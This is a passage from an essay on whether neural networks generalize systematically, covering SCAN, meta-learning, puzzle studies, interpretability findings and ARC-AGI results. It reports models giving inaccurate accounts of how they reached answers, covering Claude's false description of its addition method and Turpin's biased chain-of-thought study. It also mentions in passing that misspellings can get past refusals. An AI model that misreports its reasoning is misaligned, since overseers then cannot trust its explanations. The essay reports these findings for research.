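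Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published the best-known test, SCAN, in 2018. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni divided the commands in several ways, each time training recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on some of the commands and testing them on the rest. An answer counted as correct only if every action was right.

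| What was new in the test | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks were trained on many examples of "jump" by itself and on commands such as "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but they could hardly ever carry out "jump twice". The better result for "turn left" is probably misleading, because commands such as "walk left" include the action of turning left, so the networks had already been trained to produce it in the middle of a sequence. A person would hardly need even one example of "jump" combined with other words. After 32 different commands of this kind were added to the training, the networks' accuracy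 on the remaining "jump" commands rose to about 90%.

These results supported Fodor and Pylyshyn's third step about as well as an experiment could. Ordinary training on perfectly systematic data produced networks that were not systematic. This failure would be easy to miss with only the random test, where a network can score almost 100% on new commands without the ability that the other tests require.

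Later work makes it doubtful that the weakness lies in the design of neural networks. Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber found in 2021 that researchers had been training transformers badly for such tests. They raised accuracy on COGS, a test of turning English sentences into logical formulas, from 35% to 81% by changing a few settings, including the length of training and how the network tracked word positions.

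In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google tested an OpenAI language model on SCAN's longer commands. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, it got 16% right. With a prompt containing 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones, translate those and join the results, the same model got 99.7% right without retraining. This shows that a transformer can follow such a method reliably, but not that the model would have found the method itself, since Zhou's group supplied it and SCAN had been on the web for years.

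Success on SCAN doesn't prove systematic thought either. Vegner and colleagues note that Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues found simple modelling tricks that do well on it without any structured representation.

### Practice at learning new languages

Lake and Baroni themselves proposed a remedy in *Nature* in 2023. They reasoned that a network might become systematic if it practised being systematic, and they called the method meta-learning for compositionality. It works like this:

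1. A program invents a tiny language. Four words stand for coloured discs and three for operations, so "dax" might mean a red disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous colour three times".
2. The network receives one long input, which contains some phrases with their translations and a new phrase without one.
3. It outputs a row of coloured discs, and training corrects its weights.
4. The program invents another language, in which the words mean different things.

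Memorizing what "dax" means is useless, because the meaning changes from one episode to the next. After training the network on 100,000 of these episodes, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and tested it on languages it hadn't seen. In the examples from those languages, one colour word appeared only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, and the network had to combine it with the operations.

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who got 81% of the answers right. The network, a small transformer, got 82% right when it sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and GPT-4 got 58%. The network's mistakes also resembled people's, partly because its training included typical human errors. Lake and Baroni described another version, trained only on correct answers, as perfectly systematic. On SCAN, the method brought errors on the "jump" test below 1%, but the network still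 failed completely when the answers were longer than in training.

If these results are sound, they answer the practical worry, since an ordinary transformer became systematic through a different kind of training. Goodale and Mascarenhas disputed the results in 2023. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues ran their own tests in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) and also concluded that the challenge stands.

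Goodale and Mascarenhas took the supposedly perfect version and changed the test slightly.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 randomly generated phrases, same three operations | 51 always right, 24 sometimes, 25 never |
| A different colour for the word seen only by itself | 62% right with green, 16% with yellow (one phrase) |
| "Repeat three times" replaced by "repeat nine times" | Not learned |
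| "Repeat three times" replaced by "repeat once" | Not learned |
| Retraining without any operation of length four | Unreliable at length four |

They closely studied one phrase, which reads "red surround blue after blue thrice" when ordinary words replace the invented ones. Blue is the colour seen only by itself. "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, "blue thrice" means three blues, and "after" puts the second part first, so the right answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the possible pairings of words with colours, or 64% when the examples came in shuffled order. Some of the wrong answers would be right if the phrase were bracketed differently, but others don't fit any reading.

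Lake and Baroni had tested almost the same phrase, with blue in place of red, and the network got it right. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The answer to the earlier phrase is six blue discs whatever order the operations come in, so the network could get it right without getting the order right. The comparison therefore slightly overstates the network's inconsistency, but the earlier success is also weaker evidence for Lake and Baroni's claim.

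The failures with "repeat once" and "repeat nine times" are the most damaging. In training, operations produced between two and eight discs, and the network failed just one disc outside that range. It failed even when the input contained both the phrase and its nine-disc translation, so that it only had to copy the answer.

Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of 200 validation languages reused a combination of operations from training, with only the words and colours changed. The network could have succeeded on those by recognizing a familiar pattern and filling in the new words. When they ran each test question ten times, accuracy on the three worst languages was 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst language, the network confused the word for "twice" with the word for "three times". They apparently tested the version trained to imitate people, including their mistakes, so some of these errors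 may be imitated. That can't explain the errors of the version that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested.

Neither group ran the new tests on people. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that people might do just as badly, though they strongly suspect otherwise. Someone who understands "three times" and "five times" would very likely understand "four times" too.

### Is the gap closing?

Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, wrote in August 2025 that a gap in combining ideas remains but is "smaller than ever before". Their evidence comes mainly from large language models. One model wrote a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, which is unlikely to have been in its training text. In one count, about 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared, and most of them were still grammatical. The remaining failures are odd.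 For example, a misspelling, a change of tone or different capitalization can get a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse.

This conflicts with the two critical papers less than their titles suggest. The critics tested a small network trained only on coloured discs and showed that this training hadn't made it systematic. Griffiths and colleagues are discussing models with a hundred thousand times as many weights and far more varied training. Such models often combine ideas in ways that look new, but nobody outside the companies knows what was in the training data. Vegner and colleagues therefore think claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves. Tests of large models are thus harder to interpret than experiments on small networks, but the results from small networks reveal little about large ones.

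### Altered school problems

Researchers who cannot control the training data can still change a well-known problem and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. In a second test they added remarks that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

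| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 95% | 93% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning. The middle column is evidence against that for these two models, since changing the numbers made little or no difference to their scores. Weaker models' scores fell more. The last column is stronger evidence for their conclusion, but there was no human comparison, and schoolchildren make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils worked out an age from the numbers. Children learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and a model trained on such problems could easily learn the same thing.

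Arian Hosseini and colleagues tested combination more directly in 2024 by joining two school math problems, so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. If its errors are independent, a model that gets 90% of single problems right should get about 81% of the pairs right. Most models did worse than this calculation predicts. The shortfall was larger in small, cheap models and in those specialized in mathematics, which suggests that training on a narrow range of problems can raise a score more than it improves the underlying ability.

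### The puzzle study and its critics

These problems take only a few steps. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models trained to write long chains of thought on puzzles that can be made longer or shorter. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

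On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size all the models failed every time. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. The Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and that river crossing is much rarer, so familiarity probably helped the model with the Tower of Hanoi.

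Critics soon found faults in the design. Alex Lawsen pointed out, in a reply that began as a joke and had errors of its own, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of travellers can't all cross in a boat for three, but the study had counted the models' failure on these puzzles as a failure of reasoning. He also noted that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could write, and that models could write a short program to solve them, though such programs are in the textbooks too.

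The limit on text explains less of the failure than Lawsen thought. At roughly ten tokens a move, the ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was allowed, and the models were already failing at that size. The scoring explains more, because one wrong move made the whole answer count as wrong, so errors accumulated as in LeCun's objection. A model that got 99.5% of moves right would solve the ten-disk puzzle in only 0.6% of attempts. People who understand the puzzle well would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, at least if they didn't check their work.

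Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles later that summer. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs, so the study was wrong about that puzzle. It was at least partly right about Hanoi, where models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could work in stages.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They asked the model for only one move at a time. For each move they collected several answers, discarded badly formed ones, and kept asking until one answer had a large enough lead in votes. The researchers supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program kept track of the disks. A sceptic can fairly say that much of the intelligence was in this arrangement, which resembles the mixed systems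 that Minsky had wanted. The result also shows that a model may fail at a long task because small errors accumulate, rather than because it can't take the individual steps.

The models in these puzzle studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. Eponon and colleagues argued in 2026 that failures to combine known parts are architectural and that scale won't remove them, but their evidence includes older work, such as SCAN and Hosseini's tests of models from 2024. A fixed architectural limit is also hard to reconcile with Zhou's result, in which a new prompt raised one network's score from 16% to 99.7%. Testing the models of 2026 would require new problems of the same kind, because the kiwi and disk puzzles have been public long enough to have entered the training data.

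### Does the design explain the behaviour?

Even if a future network passed every one of these tests, Goodale and Mascarenhas would say that it hadn't met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They describe a language with two names and one verb, which allow only four sentences. A mind could store those four as a list and behave perfectly systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four rather than just three.

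Eponon and colleagues make a similar point using Aizawa's example from astronomy. They compare chain of thought and training on human feedback to Ptolemy's special assumption, because these methods produce the right behaviour without making it follow from the design.

This is a weak objection to the idea that neural networks can be generally intelligent. A network that reliably combines ideas is useful even if its design didn't guarantee that it would, just as Ptolemy's tables were useful for predicting where Venus would be. But without knowing why a network is systematic, nobody can be sure it will stay systematic outside the tests. Lake and Baroni's network, for example, seemed perfect but failed when someone asked it to repeat a colour nine times.

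Another possible explanation depends on the data as well as the design. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that for four sentences a list is probably the most efficient method. But 1,000 names and 100 verbs make 100 million sentences of the form "John loves Mary". A network that must handle them all with limited room does better to store the 1,100 words and a way of combining them. The systematic solution is then also the more efficient one, much as Goodale and Mascarenhas say it is for symbol systems.

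In a related argument, Griffiths and colleagues say that language, mathematics and computer code are symbolic systems, so any learner that models them well will behave nearly as those systems do, whatever goes on inside it. Symbols would then describe the problem that a mind has to solve, and networks would describe how the mind solves it, with some errors. They concede that networks have shown these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced.

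This account predicts gaps where a network has had little practice, which fits the results for "jump", for yellow discs and for nine repetitions. It leaves open whether a trained network stores words and ways of combining them, or many overlapping shortcuts that cover most cases. Vegner and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot decide this, and that researchers have to look for the parts inside the network, where they have already found some mechanisms that resemble symbols.

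## What is found inside trained networks

Two programs can give the same answers by different methods. If one stores the sum of every pair of whole numbers up to 100 and the other adds, they will agree on every test in that range, and only a test with larger numbers will show the difference. With a language model trained on much of the web, it is hard to know which questions its training data did not cover.

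Psychologists have the same problem with animals. Vegner and colleagues recall that some animals seemed to understand "same" and "different", until experiments showed that some of them were responding to how varied a set of items was. But with a network, unlike an animal, researchers can record every number inside it, change any of them, and run it again on exactly the same input.

### Reading activity and changing it

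Researchers usually study what a network represents with a probe, a small separate program that learns to guess some fact from the activity of the network's units. They run the network on thousands of inputs for which they know the fact, record the activity, train the probe on some of the recordings, and test it on the rest. If the probe guesses well, the activity contains information about that fact.

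This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes could recover properties that were only random noise in the input. They also describe a transformer whose activity revealed the hidden variables of its task, although it failed on new kinds of problem where using those variables would have helped. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself from traces of the raw input that remain in the network's activity.

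Changing the activity is a better test, because it separates activity that drives the answer from activity that merely accompanies it. Researchers change the activity to what it would be if the fact were different, leave the rest of the network alone, and see whether the output changes to match. The evidence is strongest when they predict the new output beforehand, since random damage also changes the output but rarely produces the predicted answer.

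### Addition on a clock face

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains nearly the whole method one small network used to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do after 12, so 100 + 50 is 37 (150 − 113). The network was a single-layer transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4.

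The trained network represents numbers as angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 o'clock the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 o'clock they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

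The real network used five circles at once. The number n sits at an angle of 360 × k × n/113 degrees, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the circle. Each possible answer gets a score, which is the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum, added up over the circles. Here are the scores of three possible answers to 100 + 50, if every circle counts equally:

| Circle (k) | 37 | 38 | 45 |
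|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The first circle alone could hardly tell 37 from 45, which are about three degrees apart on it. The other circles settle the matter.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. The network had learned to use trigonometry during training, without being programmed to.

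In its first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the training pairs and did very badly on the others. Over the next 8,000 passes its scores barely moved, while the circles slowly formed inside it. Then it lost the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Someone who tested only its answers after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorize, but at least in this case, the ability that later appeared suddenly had been developing gradually.

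The network generalized only because its training included a constant pressure towards small weights, or some similar restraint. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce different mechanisms, though its title proposes a common algorithm behind them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to do the sums with pictures. So ordinary training can turn a network that memorizes into one that calculates. These results don't show how often this happens in a language model, since few things people write about have such a neat solution.

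### A board the network never saw

Marcus had claimed that GPT-2 lacked a model of the events it wrote about. The board game Othello offers a cleaner test than stories, because everyone agrees on what the "world" is. Players take turns placing discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, with no description of the board, the colours of the discs or the rules.

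The trained network's preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that began on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

A probe could then read the state of each square from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information came from training. Li and colleagues also edited the activity in 1,000 positions until the probe's reading of one square changed. If the edits had had no effect on the network's list of legal moves, the list would have contained an average of 2.68 mistakes for the altered board, but it contained only 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, which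 the network can't have memorized.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents the board more simply than it had seemed. It marks discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. When discs were labelled this way, a probe that only took weighted sums of the network's activations read the board with 99.6% accuracy. Such a simple probe can compute little by itself, so this largely removes the worry that the probe was working out the board instead of reading it from the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models and reported that all of them learned the layout of the board.

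The board explains only part of how the network finds legal moves. If the network always used the board, the complete board should be ready before the moves are. But from about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the moves ready in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal, so a cruder rule may be enough. Yet editing the board still changed the moves in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods. In 2024 another group, which included Adam Karvonen, looked at how the network works out the board and found many narrow rules about particular squares, which they called a "bag of heuristics".

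This refutes the claim that a network trained only to continue sequences can't form a model of what produced them. The model may still be a patchwork, and a world of 64 squares with fixed rules is among the easiest to model.

### Spiders, Texas and abstract rules

Inspecting a language model is much harder, because nobody can list in advance everything it might represent. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a method for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Its researchers replaced part of the model with a substitute made of features that mostly correspond to recognizable ideas, then tracked how one feature influenced another.

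In one test, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and the trace showed features for Texas between the question and the answer. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore identified the state first and then the capital, though the trace also showed a more direct path to the answer.

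Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of reasoning on more questions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later. They could then look for words the model was using but not writing. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" was active in its middle layers. When they swapped that pattern for the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

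On 50 questions of this kind, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model seems to have used the intermediate idea before it had the answer, because swapping the idea worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the pattern for "spider" already contains some "8".

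Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks may handle one combination and not another. They replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, making the same change whether the question was about the country's capital, language or continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. This is what one would expect if the model has a reusable part that stands for the country. A network that worked like a phrase book would instead store France's capital, language and continent as unrelated facts.

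However, across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. The failures may come from the method, which finds only ideas that have their own pattern tied to a single token. The model may also be systematic about some things and not others.

These patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but some tasks depend heavily on them. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active ones, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams hardly changed. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author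 in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the patterns a workspace, after a theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate thought. It compares the rest of the model's activity to the circuits that adjust a reader's posture without the reader noticing. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discussed the work several times with one of the researchers before publication, and the report changed partly in response (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Such outside questioning is useful when a company studies its own product, but independent groups still need to repeat the experiments.

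In 2025, Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for something closer to algebra in open language models. They gave the models patterns of arbitrary words, such as "dog lamp dog" and "cup river cup", followed by "stone key" and a blank. The answer is "stone", and knowing what stones are doesn't help. They found attention units in the early layers that label each word by its role in the pattern, as a mathematician writes A, B, A. Units in the middle layers continue the pattern of labels, and units in the late layers look up which word the next label stands for. When the researchers copied activity from one prompt to another, the answers changed as this account predicts. The evidence was clear in three of the four model families they tested and weaker in GPT-2.

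Griffiths and colleagues, including Webb, interpret such mechanisms as a form of symbol processing. They also describe "function vectors", with which researchers can, for example, record the activity that a few examples of opposites produce and add it to an unrelated prompt to make the model give opposites there too. Other mechanisms are more fragile. A known set of units completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", but small changes in syntax break it.

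Parts of these networks seem to work with variables, as the implementationists expected, though nobody programmed the rules in. This evidence supports the connectionists on the practical question of whether networks can combine concepts at all, but it doesn't show that networks can do so in every case.

### Planets without Newton

A network can also predict very well without learning the law behind its data. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had already been using this law, it should have learned the new task easily.

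The network did badly. When Vafa's group searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a nonsensical one instead of Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

The experiment tests what a network can do with its knowledge, without examining individual units. The network may still have learned something about orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses some eighty years before Newton published his law, and anyone who can continue an ellipse can predict a planet's position without any idea of force. The training rewarded only good predictions of position, so it put little pressure on the network to learn about forces. But predicting what would happen if a new moon appeared requires a law of force like Newton's, because Kepler's ellipses don't describe how one body pulls on another.

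Vegner and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a similar gap. In it, Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the networks learned to give turn-by-turn directions that were nearly always valid. But the street map implied by those directions contained roads that could not exist. In one case, forcing a detour at about 1% of the turns cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

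The Othello network was trained on random moves, which led to a wide variety of positions, while most taxi journeys follow sensible routes. That may explain much of the difference. When Vafa's group trained a network on random walks through the same streets, it handled detours better. If variety does explain the difference, a good world model depends on varied training data as well as on the kind of network, and Marcus was right that a network can predict well without having one.

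### Rules of thumb and mistaken explanations

Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the answer at around 92. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

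This method and adding on five circles are both odd, but they give the right answer to sums the network hasn't memorized. The false explanation is more worrying, and it isn't an isolated case. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments that didn't mention the pattern. A chain of thought can therefore help a model reach an answer without accurately describing how it got there.

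People also give mistaken explanations of their own behavior. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Mistaken explanations are therefore poor evidence that a system isn't intelligent. Models' reports about themselves are also sometimes accurate. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted an idea such as "lightning" into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything, it named the idea in most trials.

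### How much anyone has looked at

Modular addition is the best understood of these cases, and understanding it took a lot of manual work on a network with one layer and 512 hidden units. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers said their tracing gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These prompts were short, and understanding even one could take hours. Researchers also tend to choose questions with a clear intermediate step, such as Texas or a spider, because they know what to look for in those. The successes show that a language model can work in this way, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

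The same limits apply to sceptics who point to the parts that nobody has explained. Li and colleagues first reported that simple weighted sums could not recover the Othello board, with error rates that never fell below 20%. Weighted sums could recover it once the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

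## Comparisons with people: new puzzles, amount of data and continued learning

Inspecting a large network is slow and reveals little about the last of the five doubts, that networks cannot learn new things the way people do. To test that doubt, researchers give people and networks the same unfamiliar task and compare how much practice each needs. Ordinary exams are unsuitable because a model may have been trained on the answers, and a clever person who has never studied law would fail a bar exam.

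### Puzzles without instructions

Chollet published a test of this kind in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. In one task, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and the second is the same grid with every black area enclosed by the lines turned yellow. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every square correct.

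This test is now called ARC-AGI-1, the first of three versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the coloured grids but often requires several rules at once. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the designers also wanted tasks that a computer couldn't solve just by trying huge numbers of simple programs, the method that won the first contest in 2020.

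ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format. On each turn the player sees a picture of 64 by 64 squares and can press one of up to five keys, click on a square or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

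| Date | System | Version | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | 1 | About 20% | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3-preview | 1 | 75% | $200 a task |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, with more computation | 1 | 88% | Over $1,000 a task |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 2 | 17.6% | $1.17 a task |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 | 85.0% | $1.87 a task |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.5% | – |
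| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 3 | 62.7% | About $475 a game |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's set-up | 3 | 99.9% | About $340 a game |

The figures for o3-preview and GPT-5.1 come from a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), so the costs given for the early runs are rough. By July 2026, models had little room left to improve on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

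These scores probably overstate how well models handle real novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that the leading models had practised on very large numbers of similar tasks, whether or not their developers intended it. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC uses these numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on the new games, despite its 85% on the second set of grids.

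The results also bear on the strong scaling hypothesis. According to the Foundation, models that answer without a chain of thought still did badly on even the easy 2019 grids in March 2026, after years of growth in size and training text. Scores rose when models began to reason at length before answering. Test-time training, in which the network briefly adjusts its weights using each new task's examples, also helped, reaching 53.5% on the first version in the 2024 contest.

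### What the human scores mean

The Foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game, and kept it if at least two of them finished every level. Some people can therefore solve each game without training, but a typical person wouldn't finish them all. On ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles, Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that people solved about 64% of the harder public tasks on average, and the best models now do better.

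The scoring of the games is harsh. For each level, the Foundation counts the moves of those who finished it and takes roughly the median as the human baseline, h. A model that needs a moves gets

level score = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 30 gets 11%. Later levels count for more, and a model has to stop once it has used five times the typical number of moves. A model could thus finish every level of every game and still score 11%, which makes a low score hard to interpret.

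Even so, the scores at launch were very poor. In a game with five levels, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the marks. A model would score 0.5% if it finished only the first level in about four of the 55 games, as efficiently as the human baseline, and failed at everything else.

### Why one model got two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from two different "harnesses", the software that passes the game's pictures to the model and its moves back to the game. On the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down, and its hidden chain of thought is lost after each turn. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the hidden chain of thought between turns and condenses the earlier part of a long game so the model can keep using it.

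ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the last row, with the effort set to none, Astra still gained over 60 points, though it should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from how OpenAI's features handle the game's history rather than from preserving hidden reasoning. Either way, memory accounts for most of the gap, since the model and the games were the same.

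OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two features raised the scores of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Chollet told The Decoder that such settings are fair if they were not developed for the test and are available to every customer. Comparisons between models still have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored on the standard harness.

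OpenAI's set-up seems fairer for a comparison with people, because someone playing a game remembers why she made her last move without writing it down. In that set-up, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that won these games to need many more moves than a person, and reported that this expectation was wrong.

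Astra's notes are also relevant to the old dispute between connectionists and supporters of symbolic AI. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, with coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. When ARC Prize let it run programs, it played a maze game with guards by writing separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict where the patrols would go. This resembles the mixed systems Minsky wanted, but a trained network wrote the symbolic parts itself, as it needed them.

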